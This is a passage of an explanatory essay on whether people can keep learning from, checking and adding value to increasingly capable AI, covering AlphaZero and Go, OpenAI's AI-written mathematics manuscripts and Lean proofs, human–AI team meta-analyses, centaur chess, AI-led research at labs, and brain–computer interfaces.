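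The test was small, with only 12 to 16 positions per player at each stage, so a gain of 6 points is a single extra correct answer. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement might have come from getting used to the task. The researchers did not test whether the grandmasters won more games afterwards. The most important limit is that the team had discarded every concept a weaker program could not learn. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn some superhuman knowledge, but not how much of AlphaZero's knowledge they could learn.

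Go provides better evidence that such learning happens outside a laboratory. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They found that the players' moves improved markedly after superhuman Go programs appeared, and that players also tried more new moves. McGinn's series of rats, monkeys and people gives little reason to expect this, since no rat improves by watching a monkey solve a problem that rats cannot solve. But the programs still beat every player, and Go is a small domain with fixed rules and a clear winner.

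### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematics is a harder test, because its subject matter has no fixed limits. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. Most were largely the work of an unnamed, unreleased AI model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published what it judged significant. An average result used about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If a specialist needed a month to absorb each group of results, which would be quick for major work, all 372 would take 31 years.

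About 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A proof can pass this check without anyone understanding why the result is true. For example, adding consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1, always gives a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on. The proof is that 1 is 1², and adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² gives n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)². Anyone who can do the algebra can check that proof and still have no sense of why the pattern holds.

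A square of n rows of n coins can be enlarged to the next size by adding n coins along one side, n along an adjacent side, and one in the corner. That takes 2n + 1 coins, which is the next odd number. Someone who sees this can go on to ask, for instance, how many blocks it takes to enlarge a cube, while someone who has only checked the algebra knows that the statement is true but has no obvious next step. The mathematician William Thurston made a similar point in 1994 about the four-colour theorem, which had been proved with a long computer calculation. He thought the controversy over the proof had little to do with doubt about the result, and reflected people's wish to understand the proof as well.

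Lean checks only the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the one in the paper. In September, for example, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. People may therefore have one proof that a computer has checked and another that they can read, with no guarantee that the second is correct.

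Experts soon found mistakes in the October manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew three within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but he is more worried about the majority that have not been checked in Lean. The group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings.

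The proofs were more often correct than understood. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of them so far. One was presented as settling the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of it for as long as he had known her. The AI's version came with a Lean proof, but she told him that it read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics" and that it mentioned earlier research without ever explaining it. The mathematician Melissa Lee reports that a senior colleague could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, though Hector Pasten in Chile found that the ones he looked at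 cited other people's work better.

These complaints are mostly about bad writing rather than strange ideas. OpenAI described the files as raw research data, not polished articles. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI's paper about a smaller release in August, says that OpenAI staff helped prepare those manuscripts. Human authors can also make a simple idea incomprehensible by writing badly, and in a year or two mathematicians may find that many of the proofs become short and clear once rewritten. If experts worked on a proof for a decade and still had only a list of valid steps, that would be much better evidence for something like closure.

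The clearest case so far of people accepting a result without understanding it came a few weeks later. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, on which much of particle physics depends, is mathematically sound. This is half of another famous problem. The written proof is 1,147 pages long and the Lean version about a million lines. A committee of five outside physicists checked that the Lean version addressed the right question, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

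Yet Edward Witten, who helped formulate the official problem, did not describe the proof as alien. It builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s, and Witten believes that ten Balabans could have finished the proof by the 1990s. His account suggests that the obstacle for people was the amount of work rather than the strangeness of the ideas. He expects the other half of the problem, for which no such earlier work exists, to take much longer.

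Mathematicians have also worked for decades with proofs too large for any one of them to understand fully. The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles. Hardly anyone understands the whole, but each part had at least one author who understood it. The October manuscripts had no such author, so someone has to work to understand them afterwards, and may get little reward for it when the result is already public.

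### What people keep if they can only check

A reliable check lets people use the work of a system they don't trust, even when they can't understand it, because a false proof fails however clever or dishonest its author is. Bodkin and colleagues write that approving AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless. That is true of an engineer who approves code without reading it, but too strong for a theorem with a Lean proof, provided someone has confirmed that the Lean statement matches the intended theorem. Confirming this is a real contribution that people are still well placed to make. The five physicists only had to see that a million lines of code answered the question physicists had asked, without following the code itself.

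People could lose that role if they could no longer understand the questions. Some questions in OpenAI's October release were very specific or ran against what experts believed. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of these questions, and suggested that the model had posed them. OpenAI did not respond on that point. People usually find the next question worth asking by understanding a proof. If a model chose the questions, answered them and defined the concepts that the answers relied on, people could confirm that each proof was valid without knowing what it was about.

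In most other areas no such check exists. Engineers can test software, but only on cases that someone has thought to include. A finance ministry that receives a tax plan from an AI system can't prove that the plan will work. It can wait several years to see what happens, and even then it won't know what a different plan would have done. If officials don't understand the reasoning, they can accept the plan or refuse it, but they can't easily amend it. On the test of control, this leaves them with a veto and not much else, and a veto becomes expensive to use if the system's advice has usually been good. (Whether a person who reviews such advice improves the outcome is a separate matter.)

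Bodkin and colleagues propose protecting human understanding inside AI companies by testing it. An independent auditor would choose a piece of research or code and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. No single person would have to understand everything, as long as the team did between them. If they failed, work on that piece would stop, along with any release that depended on it, until they could explain it. Repeated failures would bring harsher consequences.

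The audits would test only a sample of the work, which keeps the cost down, and people who know they may have to explain something tend to check it more carefully. But even this demanding scheme doesn't require staff to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can do that well. It would preserve people's understanding of how they build AI systems more than of how the systems reach their conclusions. It would also limit a company's research to the pace at which its staff could learn, while competitors without the audits would face no such limit.

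## What does a person add when the machine is better?

An official who can only accept or refuse an AI system's tax plan still adds something if the refusals do more good than harm. In the pessimistic argument, this kind of contribution distinguishes being subordinate from being left behind. Psychologists and computer scientists have measured it by giving the same task to people alone, to an AI system alone, and to a team in which people can consult the system. The AI has helped if the team does better than the people alone, but the people have helped only if the team also does better than the AI alone. A team that does better than both shows what researchers call complementarity, or synergy.

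### Teams against their better member

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. These gave 370 comparisons, on tasks that ranged from classifying images to writing code. Because the experiments scored performance in different units, the researchers converted each result into an effect size called Hedges' g:

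g = J × (M₁ − M₂)/s

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the two groups, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary within a group. J is a correction for small samples, about 0.98 with 20 people in each group. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 marks, a g of 0.5 means one group's average was about 5 marks higher than the other's.

On average, the teams scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than the better member working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would have outscored about 74 per cent of people working alone, but only about 41 per cent of attempts by the better member. So in most of these experiments the AI helped the people, but an organisation that cared only about the score would have done better to use the better member alone.

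The average hides a sharp split. Where people were better than the AI, the team beat both of them, with a g of 0.46. Where the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone, with a g of −0.54. One experiment in the collection used the same design and the same type of participant for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
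| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone suggests that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can see when the AI has confused two kinds of sparrow, but a person who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for rejecting the AI's answer and will often reject a correct one.

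These results may understate what people in general can add. Vaccaro and colleagues could include only tasks that people and AI could each attempt alone, which leaves out work that needs both. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the job. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, had a slightly positive result (0.19), but there were too few of them to rule out chance. The comparison is also a little unfair to teams, because it sets them against whichever member turned out to do better, which an organisation would have to guess beforehand.

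### The same pattern with newer AI

Most of the AI in those experiments was much simpler than today's, so the 2024 figures are now mainly of historical interest. The same three researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to search for experiments, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection.

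The averages hardly changed. Human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.53 and fell 0.35 short of the better member working alone. The difference between that shortfall and the 0.23 reported in 2024 may be chance, because both estimates are uncertain. The 0.35 figure also comes from only 171 effect sizes, because more than nine in ten comparisons did not test the AI by itself. Without that test, researchers can find that AI improves a lawyer's or programmer's work, but not whether adding the person improves on the AI alone.

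The new analysis has its own weaknesses. The researchers checked only about 30 papers by hand at each stage of the agents' work. They also included only peer-reviewed experiments, and because peer review is slow, many of the models tested were probably out of date by publication. More hopefully for people, teams came closer to synergy when the human and the AI did different parts of the task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too, so the division of work may not be the cause.

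People might also do better with practice. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical experiment was one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers had been correct, so people could learn little about the AI's weaknesses. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. The average g against the better member was 0.30 when people received both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, and −0.31 when they received explanations without feedback.

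This evidence is weaker than the gap suggests. The positive figure comes from 24 effect sizes, the true effect could easily be zero, and no experiment randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. Berger and colleagues also examined three experiments that had recorded every decision, and found that people learned to go along with a better AI when they had informative signals about it. Learning only to agree with a better AI brings the team up to the AI's level but no further, so people who want to add something also have to learn where the AI goes wrong.

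### An invented clinic

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 X-rays, 800 easy and 200 hard. Its AI system reads 97.5 per cent of the easy ones correctly and 60 per cent of the hard ones, or 90 per cent overall. A radiologist reads 70 per cent of each kind correctly.

| Who decides | Easy cases right (of 800) | Hard cases right (of 200) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 780 | 120 | 90% |
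| Radiologist decides everything | 560 | 140 | 70% |
| Radiologist decides the hard cases | 780 | 140 | 92% |
| Radiologist replaces the AI in a random tenth of cases | 758 | 122 | 88% |

The radiologist is far worse than the AI overall, but she adds two percentage points if she takes only the hard cases and subtracts two if she steps in at random.

She does not need to sort the cases perfectly. On average, she adds 0.10 correct answers for each hard case she takes over (0.70 − 0.60) and loses 0.275 for each easy one (0.975 − 0.70). If a fraction q of the cases she takes are hard, she breaks even when 0.10q = 0.275(1 − q), or when q is about 0.73. So nearly three-quarters of the cases she takes must be hard for her to break even, although only a fifth of all the cases are.

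Now suppose a new version of the AI is right about 75 per cent of the hard cases. Working alone, it gets 930 X-rays right. If the radiologist keeps taking the hard cases and does them as well as before, the total stays at 920, so her help now means ten fewer correct answers.

She may still know things that the new AI does not. If each X-ray has only two possible readings and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, they disagree on about 80 of the 200 hard cases. She is right in 35 of these and the AI in 45, so having her take over every hard case loses ten. If she overruled the AI only in the 35 cases where she is right, the total would rise to 965. She could therefore still contribute a lot, but instead of taking over a whole category of cases, she now has to recognize the individual cases where she is right and the AI is wrong.

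### How clinicians overrule AI

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this into a general condition. Suppose people never change an answer they and the AI already agree on. If the AI is more accurate than they are, the team beats it only when people overrule it in more cases where it is wrong than where it is right. The AI's accuracy affects this condition indirectly, because a better AI leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers to spoil.

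They applied the condition to seven sets of decisions in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final choice. The AI was real in some sets and simulated in others. In three sets, the final choices were more accurate than both the clinicians' first diagnoses and the AI's. The clinicians had initially been slightly more accurate than the AI in those three sets and less accurate in the other four. This matches the split in the 2024 meta-analysis.

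In the four failures, the teams fell behind the AI mainly because clinicians trusted themselves too much. Campagner and colleagues call these failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but in their own counts for the four sets, clinicians erred more often by rejecting the AI's advice than by following it. When the clinician was wrong and the AI was right, the clinician kept the wrong answer in 1,339 of 2,016 cases, about two-thirds. When the clinician was right and the AI was wrong, the clinician switched to the AI's wrong answer in only 169 of 1,188 cases, or one in seven. In a study of knee scans, for example, doctors correctly overruled the AI 202 times and wrongly overruled it 238 times.

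Telling people to trust the AI more would fix part of this, but it would also prevent some of the 202 good corrections. The clinicians needed a better way to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart.

### When both make the same mistakes

A second opinion is most useful when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 per cent of real cases and raise a false alarm for 1 per cent of healthy people. Among a million people, either of them alone would flag 700 of the 1,000 who are ill and 9,990 who are not, so a flagged person has only a 6.5 per cent chance of having the disease. If their errors are independent, both will flag 490 ill people and about 100 healthy ones, so someone flagged by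 both has an 83 per cent chance of being ill.

If the doctor and the AI rely on the same shadow on the same scan, however, they will flag the same people. The second flag then adds no information, and the chance that a flagged person is ill is still 6.5 per cent. A doctor who takes the AI's agreement as independent confirmation will believe it is 83 per cent and may treat many healthy people. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and people are prone to it in many settings.

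Language models learn largely from what people have written, so they might share many human mistakes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared people's and language models' predictions of real events and of the results of social science research. The people's errors and the models' errors tended to go in the same direction. Asking a model to focus on factors others might have missed weakened this tendency but did not reliably remove it.

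Shared errors matter more when a person does not know how good the AI is, which is common with new models and new tasks. Byun and Wilder worked out when such a person can be certain that using the AI's prediction will beat ignoring it. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the person's or tend to go the opposite way, the person needs to know only that the AI is somewhat informative. If the errors go the same way, the condition is

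γ < δ × n

where γ is the strongest link between the two sets of errors that the person thinks possible, δ is the weakest possible link between the AI's prediction and the truth, and n is the share of the variation in the person's own estimates that is noise. With a δ of 0.5, someone whose estimates are 40 per cent noise can tolerate a γ of up to 0.2, but an expert whose estimates are 10 per cent noise can tolerate only 0.05. People who know little can therefore be confident that the AI will help them. But in that case the AI is mostly making up for their weakness, and the arrangement is already close to automation.

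Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, argue that once a person and an AI make similar enough errors, no rule for combining their answers according to each one's confidence can beat the better of the two. Their simple formula for that limit applies only when both are barely better than guessing, so it gives no usable figure for a radiologist working with an AI that is right nine times in ten. They also leave out discussions in which a person and an AI arrive at an answer that neither had proposed. Much of the work people now do with chatbots is of that kind, and the mathematics of combining two fixed answers may not describe it well.

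### How good can the AI get before people stop helping?

Amin and colleagues calculate the range of AI ability within which a team can win. In their model, the person and the AI each draw on pieces of evidence about an unknown quantity, such as how far a disease has progressed. The overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Ability is measured as precision, so a source with twice the ability has half the average squared error. The person counts shared evidence twice, an error called correlation neglect.

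Suppose that the person's evidence is exactly as precise as what everyone knew beforehand. The formulas then give these ranges:

| Share of the AI's evidence that the person already has | AI precision at which the team beats both members (person = 1) |
|---|---|
| 25% | Anything up to about 2.6 |
| 60% | Between 0.4 and about 1.2 |
| 80% | None |

At 60 per cent overlap, a weak AI makes the person worse, because it adds little and the person counts most of it twice. A somewhat better AI helps. Once it is about 20 per cent more precise than the person, it does better alone. At 80 per cent the team never wins, and the best choice switches from the person to the AI as soon as the AI becomes the more precise of the two. (People who lost skill by relying on the AI would reach the point of replacement sooner.)

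The paper concludes that replacement is eventually unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. But this depends on how much evidence the AI can get, and in the model some may be out of its reach, such as what a nurse notices when helping a patient out of bed. If this limit keeps the AI from ever being more than twice as precise as the person, then at 25 per cent overlap the team will always outperform the AI alone. Better sensors or more complete records would raise the limit, so people's advantage depends partly on what they choose to record.

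In this model, replacement also happens only because people misuse the AI's advice. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone, because any additional information would help. Berger and colleagues also report that researchers regularly find synergy when a statistical formula, rather than a person, combines independent human and AI judgements. A clinic could therefore have its radiologist record an opinion before seeing the AI's, and let a formula weigh the two. Her knowledge would then improve the results, but she would no longer make the decision. Of the four tests, she would pass the one for contribution and fail the one for control, so the most accurate arrangement might make her a subordinate part.

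### Centaur chess

Chess has gone all the way from people beating machines to machines that hardly benefit from human help. In 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. The following year he organised a match in Spain in which he and the grandmaster Veselin Topalov could each consult a computer. People later called a team of a person and a computer a centaur, after the creature that is half human and half horse. A month before the match, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers, but with them the two drew 3–3. Both players could check their calculations by machine, so Kasparov's superior calculation counted for less.

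In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any mixture of players and computers. Several grandmasters took part with computer help. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers. Hydra, a powerful chess machine playing without human help, did not reach the quarter-finals. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with machines could matter more than being strong at chess. The amateurs were good at knowing when to defer to the programs because they had studied which ones to trust in which kinds of position, and they compared the programs when their recommendations differed.

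Centaurs kept an advantage for some years. Chess programs of that period calculated very well but misjudged certain long-term features, such as fortresses, which are arrangements of pieces that a stronger opponent cannot break through. A person who recognised a fortress could steer the program away from a useless attack. In *Average Is Over* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen still described human–machine teams as the strongest players, though he allowed that this might not last.

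Nobody can say exactly when teams of people and programs lost their advantage over programs alone, because few tournaments tested strong teams against the best programs under equal conditions. Programs improved steadily through the 2010s, and after AlphaZero appeared in 2017 they also adopted neural networks, which are much better at judging long-term features. The clearest evidence comes from correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use computers. By the early 2020s, almost every game in its world championship finals ended in a draw. A person who chooses carefully among programs may still find slightly better moves, but those moves rarely change the result when the opponent also has a nearly faultless program.

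Human help therefore remained useful for perhaps fifteen or twenty years after a machine first beat the chess champion. Other fields need not follow the same schedule. In chess, the program has all the information its human partner has about the position, and the rules never change. A doctor, a teacher or a negotiator often knows things that nobody has entered into a computer. But general AI systems have been improving faster than chess programs did, so people may have less time to learn an AI's weaknesses before a new version removes them.

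### What people still do in AI research

AI companies have more reason than most to find out when people stop helping, because they use their own models to build the next ones. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to rate who was leading.

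OpenAI announced on 6 September, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built what it calls an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's report on the announcement, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI also said that "people still set our research priorities", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

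Both companies reported on themselves, and both have a commercial interest in looking advanced. Their figures also measure how much people were involved, not how much they helped. The radiologist who replaced the AI in a random tenth of cases was involved in 100 decisions and made the results worse. A researcher who intervened at OpenAI might have rescued a failing project or just approved a step that was already correct. To tell the difference, a company would have to compare agents' results on the same projects with and without human help, as the better experiments on human–AI teams do.

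The share of the work a person does is also a poor guide to how much their contribution matters. A researcher might spend ten minutes deciding that an experiment is worth running, and agents might then spend a week running it. Measured by time, the agents did nearly all the work, but if the experiment was a bad idea, the week was wasted. The figures do suggest that people are moving from carrying out research to choosing and directing it. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) expect a similar shift across skilled work, towards specifying tasks, checking results and overseeing machines, though they concede that it has barely appeared in labour-market data so far.

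People's roles in those three jobs will not be equally secure. Checking and overseeing depend on recognising the AI's mistakes, which people in the experiments did badly whenever the AI was better than they were. Both are also limited by how much a person can read. Specifying a task depends more on knowing what one wants.

### Accuracy, goals and responsibility

All of these measurements depend on somebody having already decided what counts as a right answer. A later operation may show whether an X-ray was read correctly, but many decisions have no right answer that can be checked like this. An AI system may predict very accurately how many years each patient would gain from a donated kidney, but that prediction doesn't settle whether the kidney should go to the patient who would gain the most years or to the one who has waited longest. People's views on that question still matter, however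 accurate the AI is, because they are the ones who may need a kidney.

A client who commissions a house has to notice if it is not the one she asked for. Similarly, someone who sets a goal for an AI but cannot tell whether the AI is pursuing it controls it in name only. Goals also change as people see what is possible, and an AI that presents the options can influence which one they choose. Setting goals could keep people in charge even when they add nothing to accuracy, but only if they understand the result well enough to object to it.

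Accuracy is also too narrow a measure of a team. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) points out that a team can outperform both of its members and still perform badly, if both members were worse. It can also do better on average while making more mistakes about one group of patients. And the improvement may take more work than it is worth. In the invented clinic, the radiologist spends six minutes on each of 200 hard X-rays to gain 20 correct answers, which is an hour for every additional correct answer. That would be time well spent if the X-rays might show cancer, but few shops would pay for that much work to sort product photographs.

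Responsibility is a separate reason to involve a person. Patients may want a named doctor who can explain a decision, apologise for a mistake and lose her licence for negligence, none of which an AI system can do in the same sense. This could keep people in many jobs after they have stopped improving the results. The drawback is that the responsible person may also make the decisions worse. When the radiologist overrules the AI at random, 20 more patients in every 1,000 get a wrong diagnosis. A hospital could reasonably accept some extra wrong diagnoses in exchange for accountability, but it should know how many it is accepting.

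A responsible person also needs the power to affect what happens. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. A doctor who signs 300 AI diagnoses a day, with no time to examine any of them, is in that position. Her signature protects the hospital and the company that sold the software, but she adds no accuracy or judgement. If she can refuse to sign, order another test and have the system withdrawn when it keeps failing, her responsibility gives patients some protection even when the AI reads X-rays better than she does.

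## Could brain implants let people keep up?

A radiologist who works with an AI system has to look at a screen, think and type. Some people who build AI have proposed connecting the brain directly to the machine, so that people would share its abilities instead of having to compete with it. A brain–computer interface lets a computer read signals from the brain or send signals to it. Such devices already help some paralysed people a great deal. Whether a better one could help a healthy person keep up with AI depends on what makes people slow.

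### Three proposals

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has the most ambitious plan. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that people would gradually add machine intelligence to their brains, partly through nanobots (microscopic robots), and that human and machine intelligence would have merged by 2045. His sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps that date. He now expects devices in the 2030s to connect the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles language and planning, to artificial neurons in the cloud. These would do part of a person's thinking, much as extra cortex would. In response to the first book, the neuroscientist David Linden argued that the spaces inside the brain are too small for nanobots to move through. He also thought that Kurzweil confused collecting data about the brain with understanding it, and that only data collection had sped up enormously.

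Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016 to solve what he considers a simpler problem, the slow connection between people and computers. He said in 2018 that people needed a fast connection to the brain to be "symbiotic with AI", because fingers were too slow and "we have a bandwidth problem". (Bandwidth is the amount of information a channel can carry each second.) The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) reports that he has since claimed biological intelligence will soon be less than 1 per cent of all intelligence on Earth.

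In *The Merge* (2017), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, guessed that people would either work out how to merge successfully with AI or serve as its "biological bootloader" and then fade into a side branch of evolution. A bootloader is a small program that starts up a computer and is then no longer needed. Altman argued that two species that both want to dominate will come into conflict, so it would be better for people and AI to be one team.

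However, connecting two parties doesn't give them the same aims, and if only some people merged, they could come into conflict with everyone else. Altman also used the word "merge" loosely. He said it could mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot, and that phones and social media had already begun it. A friendship with a chatbot might be a symbiosis, but it would not make anyone think faster. Altman has kept to the idea, though with less urgency. The Nation quotes a 2025 post in which he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", and a May 2026 message in which he said OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people, not entities to replace them.

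The newsletter Hyperdimensional makes a similar case for humanity as a whole. Its author finds it hard to imagine how people will keep a collective grasp on the world unless humans and machines merge faster.

### From electrode to sentence

Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received Neuralink's first human implant in January 2024. Vance's magazine article *The Merge*, which has the same title as Altman's essay, describes the operation. A surgeon removed a circular piece of skull, and a robot sewed very fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, which controls movement. A device about the size of a coin sits in the skull and sends the electrodes' signals to a computer wirelessly.

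Each electrode picks up spikes, the brief electrical pulses of nearby neurons. Many neurons in the motor cortex fire faster when a person tries to move in a particular direction, even if the muscles no longer respond. To calibrate the system, the person attempts known movements while software records which neurons fire. The software then fits a rule, called a decoder, that converts firing rates into commands.

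Suppose one neuron fires more when Arbaugh tries to move his hand right, and another when he tries to move it left. A simple decoder could set the cursor's speed at 2 × (R − L) centimetres a second, where R and L are the numbers of spikes from the first and second neurons in the last tenth of a second. With five spikes from the first and one from the second, the cursor moves right at 8 centimetres a second. Real decoders combine hundreds of signals, and engineers have to recalibrate them as the signals drift.

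In the BrainGate trial, two people with paralysis typed by trying to move individual fingers as if at an ordinary keyboard. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* (2026) explains that an AI model predicted which letter each attempt most likely corresponded to. A language model then corrected the result, much as a phone corrects hasty typing. According to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026), the participants needed as few as 30 sentences for calibration. One of them reached 22 words a minute, with errors in 1.6 per cent of words, and both used the system at home.

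The best evidence of long-term use comes from a speech implant. Nicholas Card and colleagues described a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, whose implant decodes the words he tries to say. Over nearly two years, he used it for more than 3,800 hours to talk to his family and keep a full-time job, averaging about 56 words a minute.

### Neuralink and Merge Labs in late 2026

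Neuralink had implanted its device in 12 people by September 2025, 21 by January 2026 and more than 30 by November 2026, which is steady growth but still the scale of a medical trial. Elon Musk promised high-volume production and entirely automated surgery in 2026, according to a Reuters story carried by Newsmax (*Musk*, 2025). In November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration let the company start its first pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains experimental and that the trial is for people with ALS.

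Most of the performance figures come from Neuralink itself. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's announcements, reports that some participants typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of ten fingers, and that one uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day. Neuralink says it has recorded no serious harm from the device. But some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain pulled back after surgery, and Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* (2024) reports that only 10 to 15 per cent of his electrodes were working. The company says later changes gave better signals in 18 of the next 20 people.

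Altman helped found a competitor, Merge Labs, which launched in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says he did so in a personal capacity. The founders want to reach far more neurons without pushing wires into the brain. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* (2026) describes a plan to use ultrasound, which can reach many centimetres into the brain, whereas current electrodes reach only a few millimetres. Special proteins inside the neurons would make their activity easier to detect with ultrasound.

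Most of this technology didn't exist in usable form when Merge Labs launched. Getting the proteins into the brain would probably take a gene therapy, and no current one spreads widely enough. A large enough dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Co-founder Alex Blania said the work would probably take many years. As of late 2026, Merge Labs is a research programme, and Neuralink's implant is an experimental aid for people with paralysis. Neither company has shown that a device can make a healthy person think better.

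### Messages from brain to brain

If the body slows people down, directly connected brains should communicate faster than people talking. In 2014 Carles Grau and colleagues sent the words "hola" and "ciao", coded as 1s and 0s, from a person in India to people in France. The sender wore a cap that read his brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and he imagined moving his hands for a 1 or his feet for a 0. In France, a magnetic pulse to the back of the head made the receiver see a flash of light for a 1 and nothing for a 0.

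The link carried about 2 bits a minute. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) Each letter took 5 bits, and the researchers sent each word seven times to guard against errors, so a four-letter word took 140 bits, or about 70 minutes. The receivers experienced flashes rather than the thought of a greeting, and a computer turned their reports of the flashes back into letters.

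Other experiments had similarly low rates. In 2013 Miguel Nicolelis's laboratory connected pairs of rats through implanted electrodes, and the receiving rat chose the correct lever out of two about 64 per cent of the time. If a yes-or-no message is right with probability p, it carries 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is about 0.06 bits for the rats. In a 2019 experiment called BrainNet, two people used a similar link to tell a third whether to rotate a block in a game like Tetris. The third person chose correctly 81 per cent of the time, or about 0.3 bits per decision.

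These early demonstrations mostly used crude equipment outside the skull, and implants should do better. But even a link a hundred times faster than the one to France would carry about 3 bits a second, far less than ordinary speech.

### Ten bits a second

Speech conveys an average of 39 bits of information a second, according to a 2019 study of 17 languages by the linguist Christophe Coupé and colleagues. They multiplied the number of syllables people spoke per second by the information in each syllable, which is higher when the syllable is harder to predict from the one before. Japanese speakers produce about eight syllables a second at about 5 bits each, and Vietnamese speakers about five a second at about 8 bits each, so both convey roughly 40 bits a second.

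In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate an even lower typical rate for human behaviour, about 10 bits a second. They count only differences that matter to the task, so a typist's choice of keys counts but how hard she hits them doesn't. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten letters a second at five letters a word. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1 bit on average, so she produces about 10 bits a second. By the same method, English speech at 160 words a minute comes to 13 bits a second. This is lower than Coupé's figure mainly because it takes account of longer context, which makes each word easier to predict.

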